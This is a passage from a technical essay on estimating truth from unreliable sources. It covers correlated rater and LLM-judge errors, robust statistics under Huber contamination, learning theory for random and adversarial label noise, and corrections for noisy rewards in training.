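Unanimity is misleading here too. Three independent moderators with accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent would be correct on about 99 percent of the reviews on which they all agreed. Moderators who follow the proxy are correct on about 74 percent of them. Recruiting more such moderators would bring the majority verdict closer to the proxy, and the verdict's accuracy closer to 75 percent. An audit of a random sample of reviews would expose the problem, but only because it adds information about the truth that doesn't come from the moderators' verdicts.

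This is *shared error*, which several sources make together, so it does not show up as disagreement between them. It may affect only some of the raters. Suppose three moderators are each right 80 percent of the time, but the first two had the same training and are both wrong about 10 percent of reviews, rather than the 4 percent expected if their errors were independent. Their correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.6, while the other two correlations stay at 0.36. The formula now gives an accuracy of 89 percent for each of the first two and 73 percent for the third, whose errors are independent. A learner using these figures as weights would trust the pair too much and the independent moderator too little.

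Torrance (1994) found the same pattern in simulations of medical tests. The method underestimated the error rates of dependent observers and overestimated those of independent observers in the same group. It also usually overestimated how common the disease was when fewer than half the people had it. Torrance considered the method most dangerous when the disease is rare and the test gives many false positives, as is common in screening.

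A fourth rater allows a partial check. If errors are independent, the products c₁₂c₃₄, c₁₃c₂₄ and c₁₄c₂₃ must all be equal. With a fourth moderator who is independent and also 80 percent accurate, the first product would be 0.216, because it includes the similarly trained pair, and the other two would be 0.130. With enough reviews, the learner would notice the difference. If all four follow the same proxy, however, the three products are equal and the check does not detect the bias.

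Some methods use disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that does not know which of several labellers, or which mixture of them, will set the standard it has to meet. It proves that when the items come from one fixed distribution, the width of this uncertainty equals the largest rate of disagreement between any two labellers. A designer can therefore measure that rate instead of inventing a safety margin. But the guarantee covers only standards set by one of the labellers or a mixture of them. The largest disagreement between any two of the three moderators is 38 percent whether they judge the truth or the proxy, and it would be zero if they all followed the proxy perfectly.

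### Numerical readings

Comparisons work in much the same way when sources report numbers. Suppose five thermometers hang in the cold room, and each gives 100 readings with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. If the thermometers all had the same bias, their averages would differ only through noise, with a variance of 2²/100 = 0.04. If their biases differ, with a variance of σ_b², the expected variance of the averages is

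σ_b² + σ²/n

Suppose the averages are 9.0, 9.6, 10.1, 10.5 and 11.3 degrees. Their variance is 0.765, about 19 times the 0.04 that noise alone would produce. Subtracting 0.04 leaves 0.725, so the standard deviation of the biases is about 0.85 degrees.

This changes how far the learner should trust the overall average of 10.1 degrees. Treating the 500 readings as independent gives a 95 percent interval from 9.9 to 10.3. Treating the five thermometers as a random sample from a population whose biases average zero gives about 9.0 to 11.2. More readings from the same thermometers would hardly narrow the second interval, so the learner would need more thermometers. As with Airy's daily errors, a bias shared by all the readings from one source acts as noise when many sources are averaged.

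But the wider interval is still too narrow if the biases do not average to zero. If the maker calibrated all five thermometers against a standard that was 2 degrees off, each thermometer's average shifts by 2 degrees and the differences between the averages stay the same. Comparing the thermometers can therefore show how much their biases differ, but not how much bias they share.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in human labels in the same way, into a part that belongs to the item, a part that belongs to the annotator, and a part that varies from one occasion to the next. Repeating a task with the same annotator shows the last part, and comparing annotators shows how their habits differ. The item's part is hard to identify. In the paper's example, an ambiguous claim leads two annotators to the same mistake. The true label and the item's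 error both depend only on the item in the paper's equation, so labels alone reveal only their sum, just as a single thermometer reveals only θ + b.

### Substitutes for extra raters

Large training sets often have only one label per item because labels cost money. Researchers who study unreliable labels have therefore looked for substitutes for additional raters. Most assume *class-conditional noise*, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on an item's true class but not on its other features.

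One substitute is the *anchor point*, an item whose class is certain. If 10 percent of the pictures that certainly show cats are labelled "dog", then the error rate for cats is 10 percent. To find anchor points, a learner usually trains a program to predict the unreliable labels and picks the items with the highest predicted probability for each class. This assumes that such items exist, that the program's probabilities are accurate, and that labellers err as often on obvious cats as on unclear ones.

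Suppose labels are wrong 10 percent of the time, both for pictures that show a cat and for those that don't, and the most cat-like picture in the collection has a 90 percent chance of showing a cat. Its label will be "cat" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A learner that assumes the picture definitely shows a cat will estimate the error rate at 18 percent rather than the true 10 percent.

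Li, Liu and colleagues prove that a learner does not need exact anchor points if the items' true class probabilities are varied enough. Many error tables fit the labels, but under this condition the right one is the most compact in a geometric sense. Heavier mixing between classes makes a table more compact, so with two classes the right table is the one with the highest total error rate that still fits. Varied probabilities are a milder assumption than anchor points, but they are still an assumption about the true probabilities, which the learner does not see.

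Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, use similar items instead. They assume that a picture and its two nearest neighbours, as measured by the features a neural network extracts, all belong to the same true class. The three labels can then stand in for three raters of one picture. Write p for the share of cats, e₁ for the chance that a cat gets the label "dog", and e₂ for the chance that a dog gets the label "cat". Then

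- one label is "cat" with probability p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₂
- two labels are both "cat" with probability p(1 − e₁)² + (1 − p)e₂²
- all three are "cat" with probability p(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − p)e₂³

The learner counts how often each case occurs across the whole collection and solves for the three unknowns. This is safer than overriding a picture's label whenever its two neighbours both disagree with it, which goes wrong when both neighbours have wrong labels.

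The method requires neighbours to share a class. According to figures cited by Liu and colleagues, they do so more than 99 percent of the time when the features come from a network trained on correct labels, and about 80 percent of the time when it was trained on unreliable ones. A learner without correct labels is in the second situation. The method also requires the neighbours' errors to be independent, which is doubtful for similar pictures. Someone who mistakes one husky for a wolf will probably make the same mistake with the next, and the calculation will then underestimate the error rate.

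When pictures carry labels for several objects, the labels for other objects can serve as raters. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) proves that the labels for "sea" and one related object are not enough to find the error rate for "sea". Three labels, such as "sea", "blue" and "dolphin", are enough if the labels "blue" and "dolphin" are independent among pictures with sea and among pictures without it. If they are not, three labels are not enough either. The paper also shows that two labels are enough when the learner already knows how one of them relates to the truth.

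Groups of items can also make up for a missing third rater. In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami (2026) study how to check whether a program's predicted probabilities are right when the only labels come from fallible annotators. If the probabilities are right, about 80 percent of the cases rated at 80 percent turn out positive. With two annotators, they split the cases into a group with low predicted scores and a group with high ones. In each group, they observe three rates, which are how often the first annotator answers yes, how often the second does, and how often both do. The six rates from the two groups determine six unknowns, which are two error rates for each annotator and the true share of positives in each group.

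Suppose the first annotator says yes 26 percent of the time in the low group and 58 percent in the high group, and the second 32 and 56 percent. The first annotator's rate rises by 32 points and the second's by 24, so the first's answers respond to the truth a third more strongly. How often both say yes within each group then determines the error rates and the true shares of positives. If both say yes 16 percent of the time in the low group and 44 percent in the high group, the first annotator errs 10 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, and the true share of positives is 20 percent in the low group and 60 percent in the high group.

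The method requires the two groups to differ in their share of positives but not in the annotators' error rates. It also still assumes that errors are independent and that the annotators do better than chance. In tests on partly simulated data, Hanada and Futami's estimates stayed close to those from correct labels. Adjusting the program to agree with the uncorrected annotations sometimes made its probabilities worse. Hanada and Futami also point out that a majority vote does not generally remove the bias.

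### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, and some combine judges from several companies in the hope that their errors will cancel. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of work on unreliable automatic graders, reports that nine leading judges amount to about two effective votes. That figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items from each of four collections. Three of the collections, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, test inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each item in these three has labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, the task is to choose the better of two answers.

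For each judge Kohli recorded which items it got wrong, and then calculated the average correlation φ between two judges' errors. The number of effective votes among k judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

This is the number of uncorrelated judges whose average error would vary as much as the real panel's. On MNLI, φ was 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with this correlation can never raise the number above 1/φ, about 2.6.

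| Collection | Effective votes | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Dawid–Skene | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 70.7% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 89.5% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors were independent. The Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on two of the datasets, which is unsurprising because it assumes that judges err independently given the true label. Even weighting the judges by their known accuracies raised accuracy on MNLI only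 to 72.2 percent.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same company than between other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94.

Part of the correlation could come from items with no clear answer, where the majority label is closer to a preference than a fact. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Human labels had more on the three inference collections, between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. That estimate is rougher, because Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pooled answers and did not track individual people across items. All four tests asked judges to choose between fixed options.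 Errors may be less correlated among newer models or among judges of longer written work.

Kohli could count the effective votes only because the correct labels were available. Without them, 90 percent agreement between two judges could mean that both are excellent or that they make the same mistakes. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) therefore lists every evaluation of the judges that is logically consistent with their answers, without assuming that their errors are independent. For the three moderators, such a list includes accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent, as well as 70, 65 and 60 percent. It excludes 85 percent accuracy for all three, because at least one of them is wrong on the 49 percent of reviews where they are not unanimous, and three moderators with that accuracy would make mistakes on at most 45 percent of reviews.

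## Robust statistics: limiting the damage without finding the cause

Comparing sources is a way to work out which of them are wrong and how often. Robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate some bad data, aims only to find estimates that bad readings cannot move far. It does not try to establish which readings are bad or why.

The standard model comes from *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, 1992), a reprint of a paper that Peter Huber first published in 1964. Each reading comes from a sound process with probability 1 − ε and from some other process with probability ε, so the data follow the distribution

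(1 − ε)P + εQ

Here P is the sound distribution, whose centre the learner wants to know, and ε is the contamination rate. Q can be any distribution, including one that produces extreme values, values slightly too high, or values that look just like sound ones.

### One bad reading in ten

Take 1,000 readings with a standard deviation of 1 around a true value of 0, and let 100 of them slip upward by 5. The mean rises by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The median, which is the middle reading, rises much less. Practically all the bad readings lie above it, so the half of the data below it consists of sound readings. It therefore sits at the point m where

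0.9 × Φ(m) = 0.5

Φ(m), the share of a standard normal distribution below m, must be 55.6 percent, so m is 0.14.

If the bad readings had slipped by 5,000, the mean would have risen by 500 but the median still by only 0.14, because the median depends on how many readings lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are. But the median is still biased by that 0.14, which is more than three times its standard error of about 0.04.

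*Short course on robust statistics* (2025), lecture notes by Po-Ling Loh, gives the general formula for the median's largest bias. This bias is Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))) standard deviations, and it occurs when all the contamination lies far to one side.

| Contamination rate | Largest bias of the median, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.57 |
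| 40% | 0.97 |
| 49% | 2.06 |

No other method has a smaller worst-case error than the median. The proof, like those about a single stream, uses two worlds that produce the same data. A tenth of the readings are bad in each. In one world the true value is 0 and the bad readings are high, and in the other the true value is 0.28 and the bad readings are low. We can choose the bad readings so that both worlds have exactly the same distribution, symmetric around 0.14. Any method then gives the same answer in both and misses by at least 0.14 in one of them. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (Adrover and Ruiz, 2025) credits Huber's original paper with showing that the median minimises the largest bias among estimators that move with the data when every reading shifts by the same amount.

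Huber's own estimators lie between the mean and the median. They treat readings near the estimate as the mean does, and count any reading beyond a cut-off distance as if it were exactly at the cut-off. When the contamination is symmetric around the truth, so that it adds noise but no bias, the right cut-off gives the smallest worst-case variance. At a contamination rate of 10 percent, that cut-off is 1.14 standard deviations. On clean normal data, this estimator's variance is 8 percent higher than the mean's, while the median's is 57 percent higher. With the 100 slipped readings, however, the estimate rises by 0.17, slightly more than the median. The estimator that best limits noise therefore does not quite minimise bias, though the difference here is small.

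### Why more data stop helping

For normal data, Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, proved how small an error any method can guarantee against all possible contamination. This is the *minimax* error, the smallest achievable worst case. For a single quantity, the squared error is of order

σ²(1/n + ε²)

where "of order" means up to a constant factor. The first term is ordinary noise, which shrinks as readings accumulate. The second is the bias that contamination can cause, and it does not depend on n. The two are equal when n = 1/ε², so more readings barely help beyond about 100 at a contamination rate of 10 percent, or about 10,000 at 1 percent. In the example, the median's typical error is 0.20 with 100 readings, 0.15 with 1,000 and 0.14 with a million.

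The formula also shows how much contamination is harmless. Noise hides the effect of up to about √n bad readings, which is about 30 in 1,000 but only 1,000 in a million. A larger data set therefore needs a smaller fraction of bad readings for its extra size to help.

In Huber's model, readings are spoiled at random. A stronger adversary sees all the sound readings before choosing which to replace. If it moves the lowest tenth to the far right, the median shifts to the point that had 60 percent of the readings below it, an error of 0.25 instead of 0.14. The error is still roughly proportional to ε, and Loh's notes prove that no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

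Contamination does more harm when the learner estimates many quantities at once. If it takes the median of each of 100 quantities separately, the bound on the total error from contamination is about ten times as large as for one quantity, because bad readings can shift all 100 medians at once. Chen, Gao and Ren show that John Tukey's many-dimensional version of the median avoids this growth. It is very slow to compute in high dimensions, but researchers have since found faster methods that do nearly as well.

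An assumption about the bad readings can remove the error floor. In *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, Kotekal and Gao (2024) assume that bad readings may be shifted by any amount but have the same normal noise as the sound ones, as the slipped readings in the example do. They prove that a suitable method's error can shrink to zero as n grows, provided that the sound readings outnumber the bad ones by a margin that grows faster than √n. The median would stay at 0.14, because it doesn't use the shape of the noise. The guarantee no longer holds if the fault that shifts a reading also changes its scatter.

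### Error bars when the contamination rate is unknown

A learner can calculate a median without knowing ε, but it needs ε to know how far off the median may be. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, point out that ε cannot be estimated from the data when Q is unrestricted, because bad readings may look just like sound ones.

The cautious solution is to assume an upper limit, such as 5 percent, and allow for a bias of 0.07 in either direction however clean the data may be. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, asked whether an interval could be narrower when the data happen to be clean and still be valid when they are not. They found that it can, but that the best achievable width is of order

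1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

in standard deviations. Even with no bad readings at all, the width shrinks extremely slowly. To halve it, the learner has to raise the number of readings to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. An ordinary interval would need 4,000.

Contamination need not involve outliers. Suppose a million clean readings are centred on 0 and their mean has a standard error of 0.001. A learner who knew they were clean could easily rule out a true value of 0.01. Now suppose the true value is 0.01 and 5 percent of the readings are bad, with an average of −0.19 and about the same spread as the rest. The overall average is again 0. With the right choice of bad readings, the distribution of all the readings matches the clean one from the far left to about five standard deviations above the centre, and a million readings will usually include none beyond that point.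 The learner therefore cannot rule out 0.01 unless it can rule out 5 percent contamination.

Not knowing ε also makes confidence regions harder to compute. When ε is known, fast methods can produce near-optimal regions for many quantities at once. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when ε is unknown, the best regions are much larger, and the paper's method of constructing them is computationally infeasible. It also proves that a broad class of fast algorithms cannot match these regions.

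Assuming that bad readings are only shifted does not fully solve this either. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) prove in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* that, under this assumption, no valid confidence interval can shrink faster than n^(−1/8) if both ε and the noise level are unknown. At that rate, halving the interval's width takes at least 256 times as many readings.

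### When half the data are bad

An estimator's *breakdown point* is the largest share of arbitrary data it can tolerate before those data can move it without limit. *Asymptotic Breakdown Point Analysis for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (2023) traces the idea to the statistician J. L. Hodges in 1967. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because a single reading can move it any distance. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest tenth of the readings and averages the rest, has a breakdown point of 10 percent. The median's is 50 percent, the highest possible for any estimator that shifts by the same amount as the readings when they all shift equally.

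The limit of one half follows from symmetry. If half the readings cluster around 0 and half around 100, either cluster could be the sound one. A method that picks the cluster at 0 is wrong by 100 if the sound readings are at 100, and the clusters could be any distance apart. When less than half the readings are contaminated, the median's error is finite, but it may still be too large for the median to be useful. At 40 percent contamination, the error can be almost one standard deviation.

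When most of the data are bad, a learner can still produce a short list of candidates, one of which is close to the truth. This is called *list-decodable estimation*. Suppose only a quarter of the readings are sound and centre on 0, while the rest form three equally convincing clusters around 10, 20 and 30. No method can tell from the readings alone which cluster is sound, but the learner can report all four centres. A single reading known to be sound would then usually be enough to identify the right one.

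The list gets longer if the learner wants more accuracy. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that for normally distributed data, a list can always include a candidate within any chosen distance of the truth, even when only a small fraction of the data is sound. Halving that distance raises the paper's upper limit on the list's length to the fourth power, so a limit of ten candidates would become 10,000.

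### Reporting a range

In 1995, the economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski worked out every value consistent with the data and a limit on the contamination, rather than looking for the best single estimate.

Suppose 60 percent of a very large number of answers are approvals, and at most 10 percent of the answers are bad. If the approval rate is p among the sound answers and q among the bad ones, then

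0.6 = 0.9p + 0.1q

The learner knows only that q lies between 0 and 1. If every bad answer is an approval, p is 0.5/0.9, or 55.6 percent. If none is, p is 0.6/0.9, or 66.7 percent. Every value in between is possible, and collecting more answers would not narrow the range.

This range describes the people whose answers are sound. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of methods that yield ranges, describes two cases that Horowitz and Manski treated. In *contaminated* sampling, whether an answer is bad is unrelated to the true opinion behind it, so the sound answers represent everyone. In *corrupted* sampling, the two may be related, for example if dissatisfied customers are more likely to give a false answer. The true opinions behind the bad answers could then be anything, and the approval rate for the whole population could be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent.

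For numerical readings, Horowitz and Manski's method finds the lowest possible mean of the sound data by discarding the highest tenth of the readings, and the highest possible mean by discarding the lowest tenth. With the 100 slipped readings, this gives a range from about 0 to 0.75. Using the median and its largest possible bias gives a narrower range, from 0 to 0.28, but only because that calculation assumes the sound readings are normally distributed, while Horowitz and Manski's makes no assumption about their distribution.

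A range also shows how much contamination a conclusion can withstand. In the approval example, the claim that most sound answers are approvals holds as long as less than 20 percent of the answers are bad. A learner may be able to tell whether ε is below 20 percent without knowing its exact value. Once the contamination rate reaches 60 percent, the data no longer rule out any value of p. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) credits Horowitz and Manski with the first formal analysis of such limits, which later work extended to any claim about the quantity of interest.

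Robust estimators add little for data of this kind. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, use the example of an election poll in which some people hide their true voting intentions. They prove that the plain average has an error of the smallest possible order, even if the contamination rate is known. One false answer among n can change the average by at most 1/n, and it looks like any other answer, so there are no outliers to remove.

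### Errors that all the data share

All these methods need some of the data to be sound, and those that give a single estimate need most of it to be sound. If all 1,000 readings are 2 units too high, the contamination rate in Huber's model is 100 percent. The mean, the median and Huber's estimators all rise by 2, and so do both ends of the Horowitz–Manski range. Nothing in the data reveals the error, as with the thermometers calibrated against a faulty standard.

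When a bias affects most of the readings, removing outliers can do more harm than good. If 600 of the 1,000 readings slip upward by 5 instead of 100, the median is about 4.03. The 400 sound readings now look like outliers, so a learner who removes outliers will discard them first.

### Rare rewards and honest noise

Robust methods can also introduce bias when the feedback is noisy but unbiased. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so its mean reward is 1 and its median is 0. Another action always gives 0.5. A learner that compares medians will prefer the second action however much data it collects, although the first gives twice as much on average.

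Huber's estimators have the same problem to a lesser degree. With a cut-off of 1.14, the estimate for the first action is about 0.13. It rises in proportion to the cut-off and reaches the correct value of 1 only when the cut-off is 9. *Robust Covariance Estimation for Approximate Factor Models* (Fan, Wang and Zhong, 2016) lets the cut-off grow with the number of readings, which reduces the bias for asymmetric data. But a larger cut-off also gives bad readings more influence.

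A learner therefore has to decide what the unusual values mean before it chooses a method, and it cannot do this from the numbers alone. In both examples, a tenth of the values lie far above the rest, but the high readings in the first were errors, while the high rewards in this one make up the whole value of the action.

If the learner knows that the rare values are genuine, it can use the *median-of-means*. As *ℓ1-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2018) describes it, the learner divides the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. With 1,000 rewards in ten groups of 100, each group contains about ten payments of 10, so the averages and their median are close to 1. The groups have to be large enough for this to work. With groups of five, 59 percent of the groups would contain no payment, and the median would be 0 again.

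The method is most useful for *heavy-tailed* noise, in which extreme values are rare but frequent enough to distort an ordinary average occasionally. If the noise has a finite variance, each group's average has at most a 25 percent chance of missing the true mean by more than two of its standard errors. The median of the averages misses by that much only if at least half of the averages do. The chance of this is at most 1.4 percent with 20 groups and at most 0.06 percent with 40 groups of the same size. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, survey estimators of this kind, whose error guarantees for heavy-tailed data are similar to those for normal data.

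The median-of-means also resists a few bad readings, because three of them can spoil at most three groups. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) proves that even when an adversary can inspect and change some of the data, the estimator's error is of the best possible order for distributions with finite variance, though not for those that rarely produce extreme values. This protection depends on having enough groups. If the 1,000 readings with 100 slipped ones are split at random into ten groups, each group has about ten bad readings, so the group averages and their median all rise by about 0.5, which is no better than the plain mean. If every reading is half a unit too high, the median-of-means is too, whatever the size of the groups.

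## Learning theory: random label errors and chosen label errors

The bad readings in Huber's model can take any value, so a robust estimator must be designed for the worst case. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs learn rules from examples, shows how much it helps a learner if the errors in its examples happen by chance. The learner here produces a rule instead of a single number. For example, it might learn to separate fake reviews from genuine ones using examples that someone has labelled, sometimes wrongly.

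### Labels that flip at random

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, study the mildest kind of error, where each label is wrong with the same probability η, regardless of the case and of whether other labels are wrong. The learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and tries to pick a rule that is wrong on at most a share e of future cases.

With perfect labels, the learner could discard any rule that made a single mistake. With flipped labels, even the correct rule disagrees with some of them, so Angluin and Laird's learner picks the rule with the fewest disagreements. A rule that is wrong on a share d of cases disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. The probability of this is

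d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule therefore disagrees with a share η of the labels, and every worse rule disagrees with more as long as η is below one half. Suppose 40 percent of labels flip. The correct rule disagrees with 40 percent of them, and a rule that is wrong on 10 percent of cases disagrees with 42 percent. The gap is 2 points, compared with 10 if no labels flipped. Detecting a gap a fifth as large takes about 25 times as many examples. In general, flips multiply Angluin and Laird's bound on the data needed by 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10 percent, 2,500 at 49 percent, and finite at any rate below 50 percent.

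The learner doesn't have to know η in advance, because the lowest disagreement rate on its list is an estimate of it. This estimate relies on the assumption that one rule on the list is exactly right, so it is consistent with the earlier result that the flip rate cannot be estimated from a stream of yes-or-no answers alone. If the best rule on the list were wrong on 10 percent of cases and the labels were perfect, the lowest disagreement rate would also be 10 percent, and the learner would mistake the rule's errors for label errors.

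### Errors that an adversary chooses

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li analyse the opposite extreme, in which an adversary supplies each example with probability β. The adversary knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li prove that no learner can guarantee an error below e unless β is less than e/(1 + e). Guaranteeing an error below 10 percent therefore requires a corruption rate below 9.1 percent.

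Their proof again uses two worlds that produce the same data. Suppose the learner asks for 1,100 examples of fake reviews and 1,100 of genuine ones. The fakes consist of 900 reviews with copied text, 100 very short reviews and 100 very long ones. The genuine reviews consist of 900 of ordinary length with original text, and again 100 very short and 100 very long ones. Two explanations fit:

- Short reviews are fake and long ones are genuine. The adversary put the long reviews among the fakes and the short ones among the genuine reviews.
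- Long reviews are fake and short ones are genuine, and the adversary did the reverse.

Either way, the adversary supplied 100 of every 1,100 examples, or 9.1 percent. Any rule the learner picks will misclassify a tenth of the real fakes or a tenth of the genuine reviews in at least one of these worlds. More examples in the same proportions would not help. At a corruption rate of β, no learner can guarantee an error below β/(1 − β). This limit grows roughly in proportion to the contamination, as it did for robust estimators.

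Random flips at the same rate would do little harm here. They would fall on all kinds of reviews alike, and about 91 percent of the short reviews would still have the correct label. The adversary leaves 1,800 examples alone and puts all its errors in the short and long reviews, so half of the labels on those are wrong. Unlike random noise, it can also invent cases that never occur naturally and change its choices as the learner's beliefs change.

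Random errors can be almost as damaging as chosen ones if the learner sees only examples with one label. Kearns and Li show that the limit of e/(1 + e) also applies to random mislabelling when a learner sees only the examples labelled "fake" and knows only an upper bound on the noise rate. Such a learner has no data on how often genuine reviews are also short. For rules that require several features to be present at once, the limit falls further as the number of features grows. With 20 yes-or-no features and a target error of 10 percent, the limit is about half a percent.

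### Error rates that vary from case to case

Most annotators make more mistakes on hard cases than on easy ones, so their errors fall somewhere between these extremes. Angluin and Laird give an example of how such errors can mislead a learner. There are two kinds of case, and the right answer to both is yes. The first kind makes up 10 percent of cases, and 60 percent of its labels are wrong. The second makes up the other 90 percent, and 48 percent of its labels are wrong. Overall, 49.2 percent of labels are wrong, which is less than half. The correct rule therefore disagrees with 49.2 percent of labels, but a rule that answers no to the first kind and yes to the second disagrees with only 47.2 percent. With enough data, the learner will almost certainly prefer the wrong rule.

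The *Massart noise* model excludes this by requiring the flip rate in every case to stay below some limit η < 1/2. The individual rates are unknown, but the right label is always more common than the wrong one, so the correct rule still has the fewest disagreements. The amount of data needed to find that rule again grows as 1/(1 − 2η)² (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022, *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*).

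Finding the rule in a reasonable time is much harder. Researchers have studied this mostly for *halfspaces*, rules that add up weighted features and answer yes if the total passes a threshold. When all labels flip at the same rate, fast algorithms can get as close as desired to the best halfspace. For Massart noise, *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) notes that until shortly before its publication, nobody knew a fast algorithm that guaranteed even 49 percent error when each label had at most a 1 percent chance of being flipped. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) presented the first fast algorithm with a useful guarantee, an error just above η.

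That may still be far from the best possible error. Suppose labels flip 30 percent of the time for one case in a hundred and never for the rest. The correct rule then disagrees with 0.3 percent of labels, but the algorithm guarantees only an error of about 30 percent. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, prove that no fast algorithm can improve on η by more than a constant factor in general, assuming a certain cryptographic problem is hard to solve. Nasser and Tiegel prove that a broad family of algorithms, which use the data only through averages, cannot beat η at all. Both results concern the worst case over all distributions of examples, and fast algorithms can do better on some well-behaved distributions.

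### Correcting for known error rates

If noise is class-conditional, so that errors depend only on the right answer, a learner that knows the error rates can remove the bias with simple arithmetic. Suppose a program grades answers, giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It passes a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and fails a correct one with probability ρ⁻. On average, a wrong answer receives ρ⁺ and a correct answer receives 1 − ρ⁻. One formula covers both:

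average observed reward = ρ⁺ + J × true reward, where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

J is Youden's J, the chance that a correct answer passes minus the chance that a wrong one does. To recover the true reward on average, the learner subtracts ρ⁺ and divides by J:

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ⁺) / J

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) proves a general version of this, which corrects any bounded measure of a classifier's errors. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the rewards used to train language models.

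With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, J is 0.7. If the grader passes 59 percent of answers, the true share of correct answers is (0.59 − 0.1) / 0.7, or 70 percent. The correction counts each pass as 1.29 and each fail as −0.14, which makes the variance of the rewards 1/0.7² = 2.04 times as large. With 1,000 answers, the correction removes an 11-point downward bias from the average but raises its standard error from 1.6 to 2.2 points.

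The variance grows as 1/J². When both kinds of error have the same rate η, J equals 1 − 2η, so flipping 40 percent of the labels gives Angluin and Laird's factor of 25. Their learner compensates with extra examples and does not correct any labels.

A learner that only has to rank cases can skip the correction. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a study of telescope data, points out that noisy labels are enough to learn which cases are more likely to be positive, and that only the cut-off between yes and no is hard to find. For the grader above, an answer with an even chance of being correct passes with probability 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 45 percent. The cut-off for the probability of a pass should therefore be 45 percent, and a learner that uses 50 percent will reject some answers that are probably correct.

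### The sign of J

Subtracting one option's average reward from another's removes ρ⁺, so the observed difference is J times the true difference. For example, if one method of answering questions is right 80 percent of the time and another 50 percent, the true difference is 30 percentage points and the observed difference is J times that.

| ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | J | Pass rate of the better method | Pass rate of the worse method |
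|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 66% | 45% |
| 40% | 60% | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 60% | −0.3 | 46% | 55% |

A learner that follows the rewards improves with the first grader, gets no guidance from the second and chooses the worse method with the third. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same three outcomes for an idealised learner that gradually shifts towards answers with above-average rewards. If p is the share of wrong answers it gives, p changes at a rate proportional to

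−J × p²(1 − p)² / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Everything here except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. A positive J affects only how long this takes, provided that the learner gives at least some correct answers to begin with. That conclusion depends on the learner being free to move. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that if a penalty keeps the learner close to its starting point, as is common when training language models, noise also lowers the accuracy it finally reaches.

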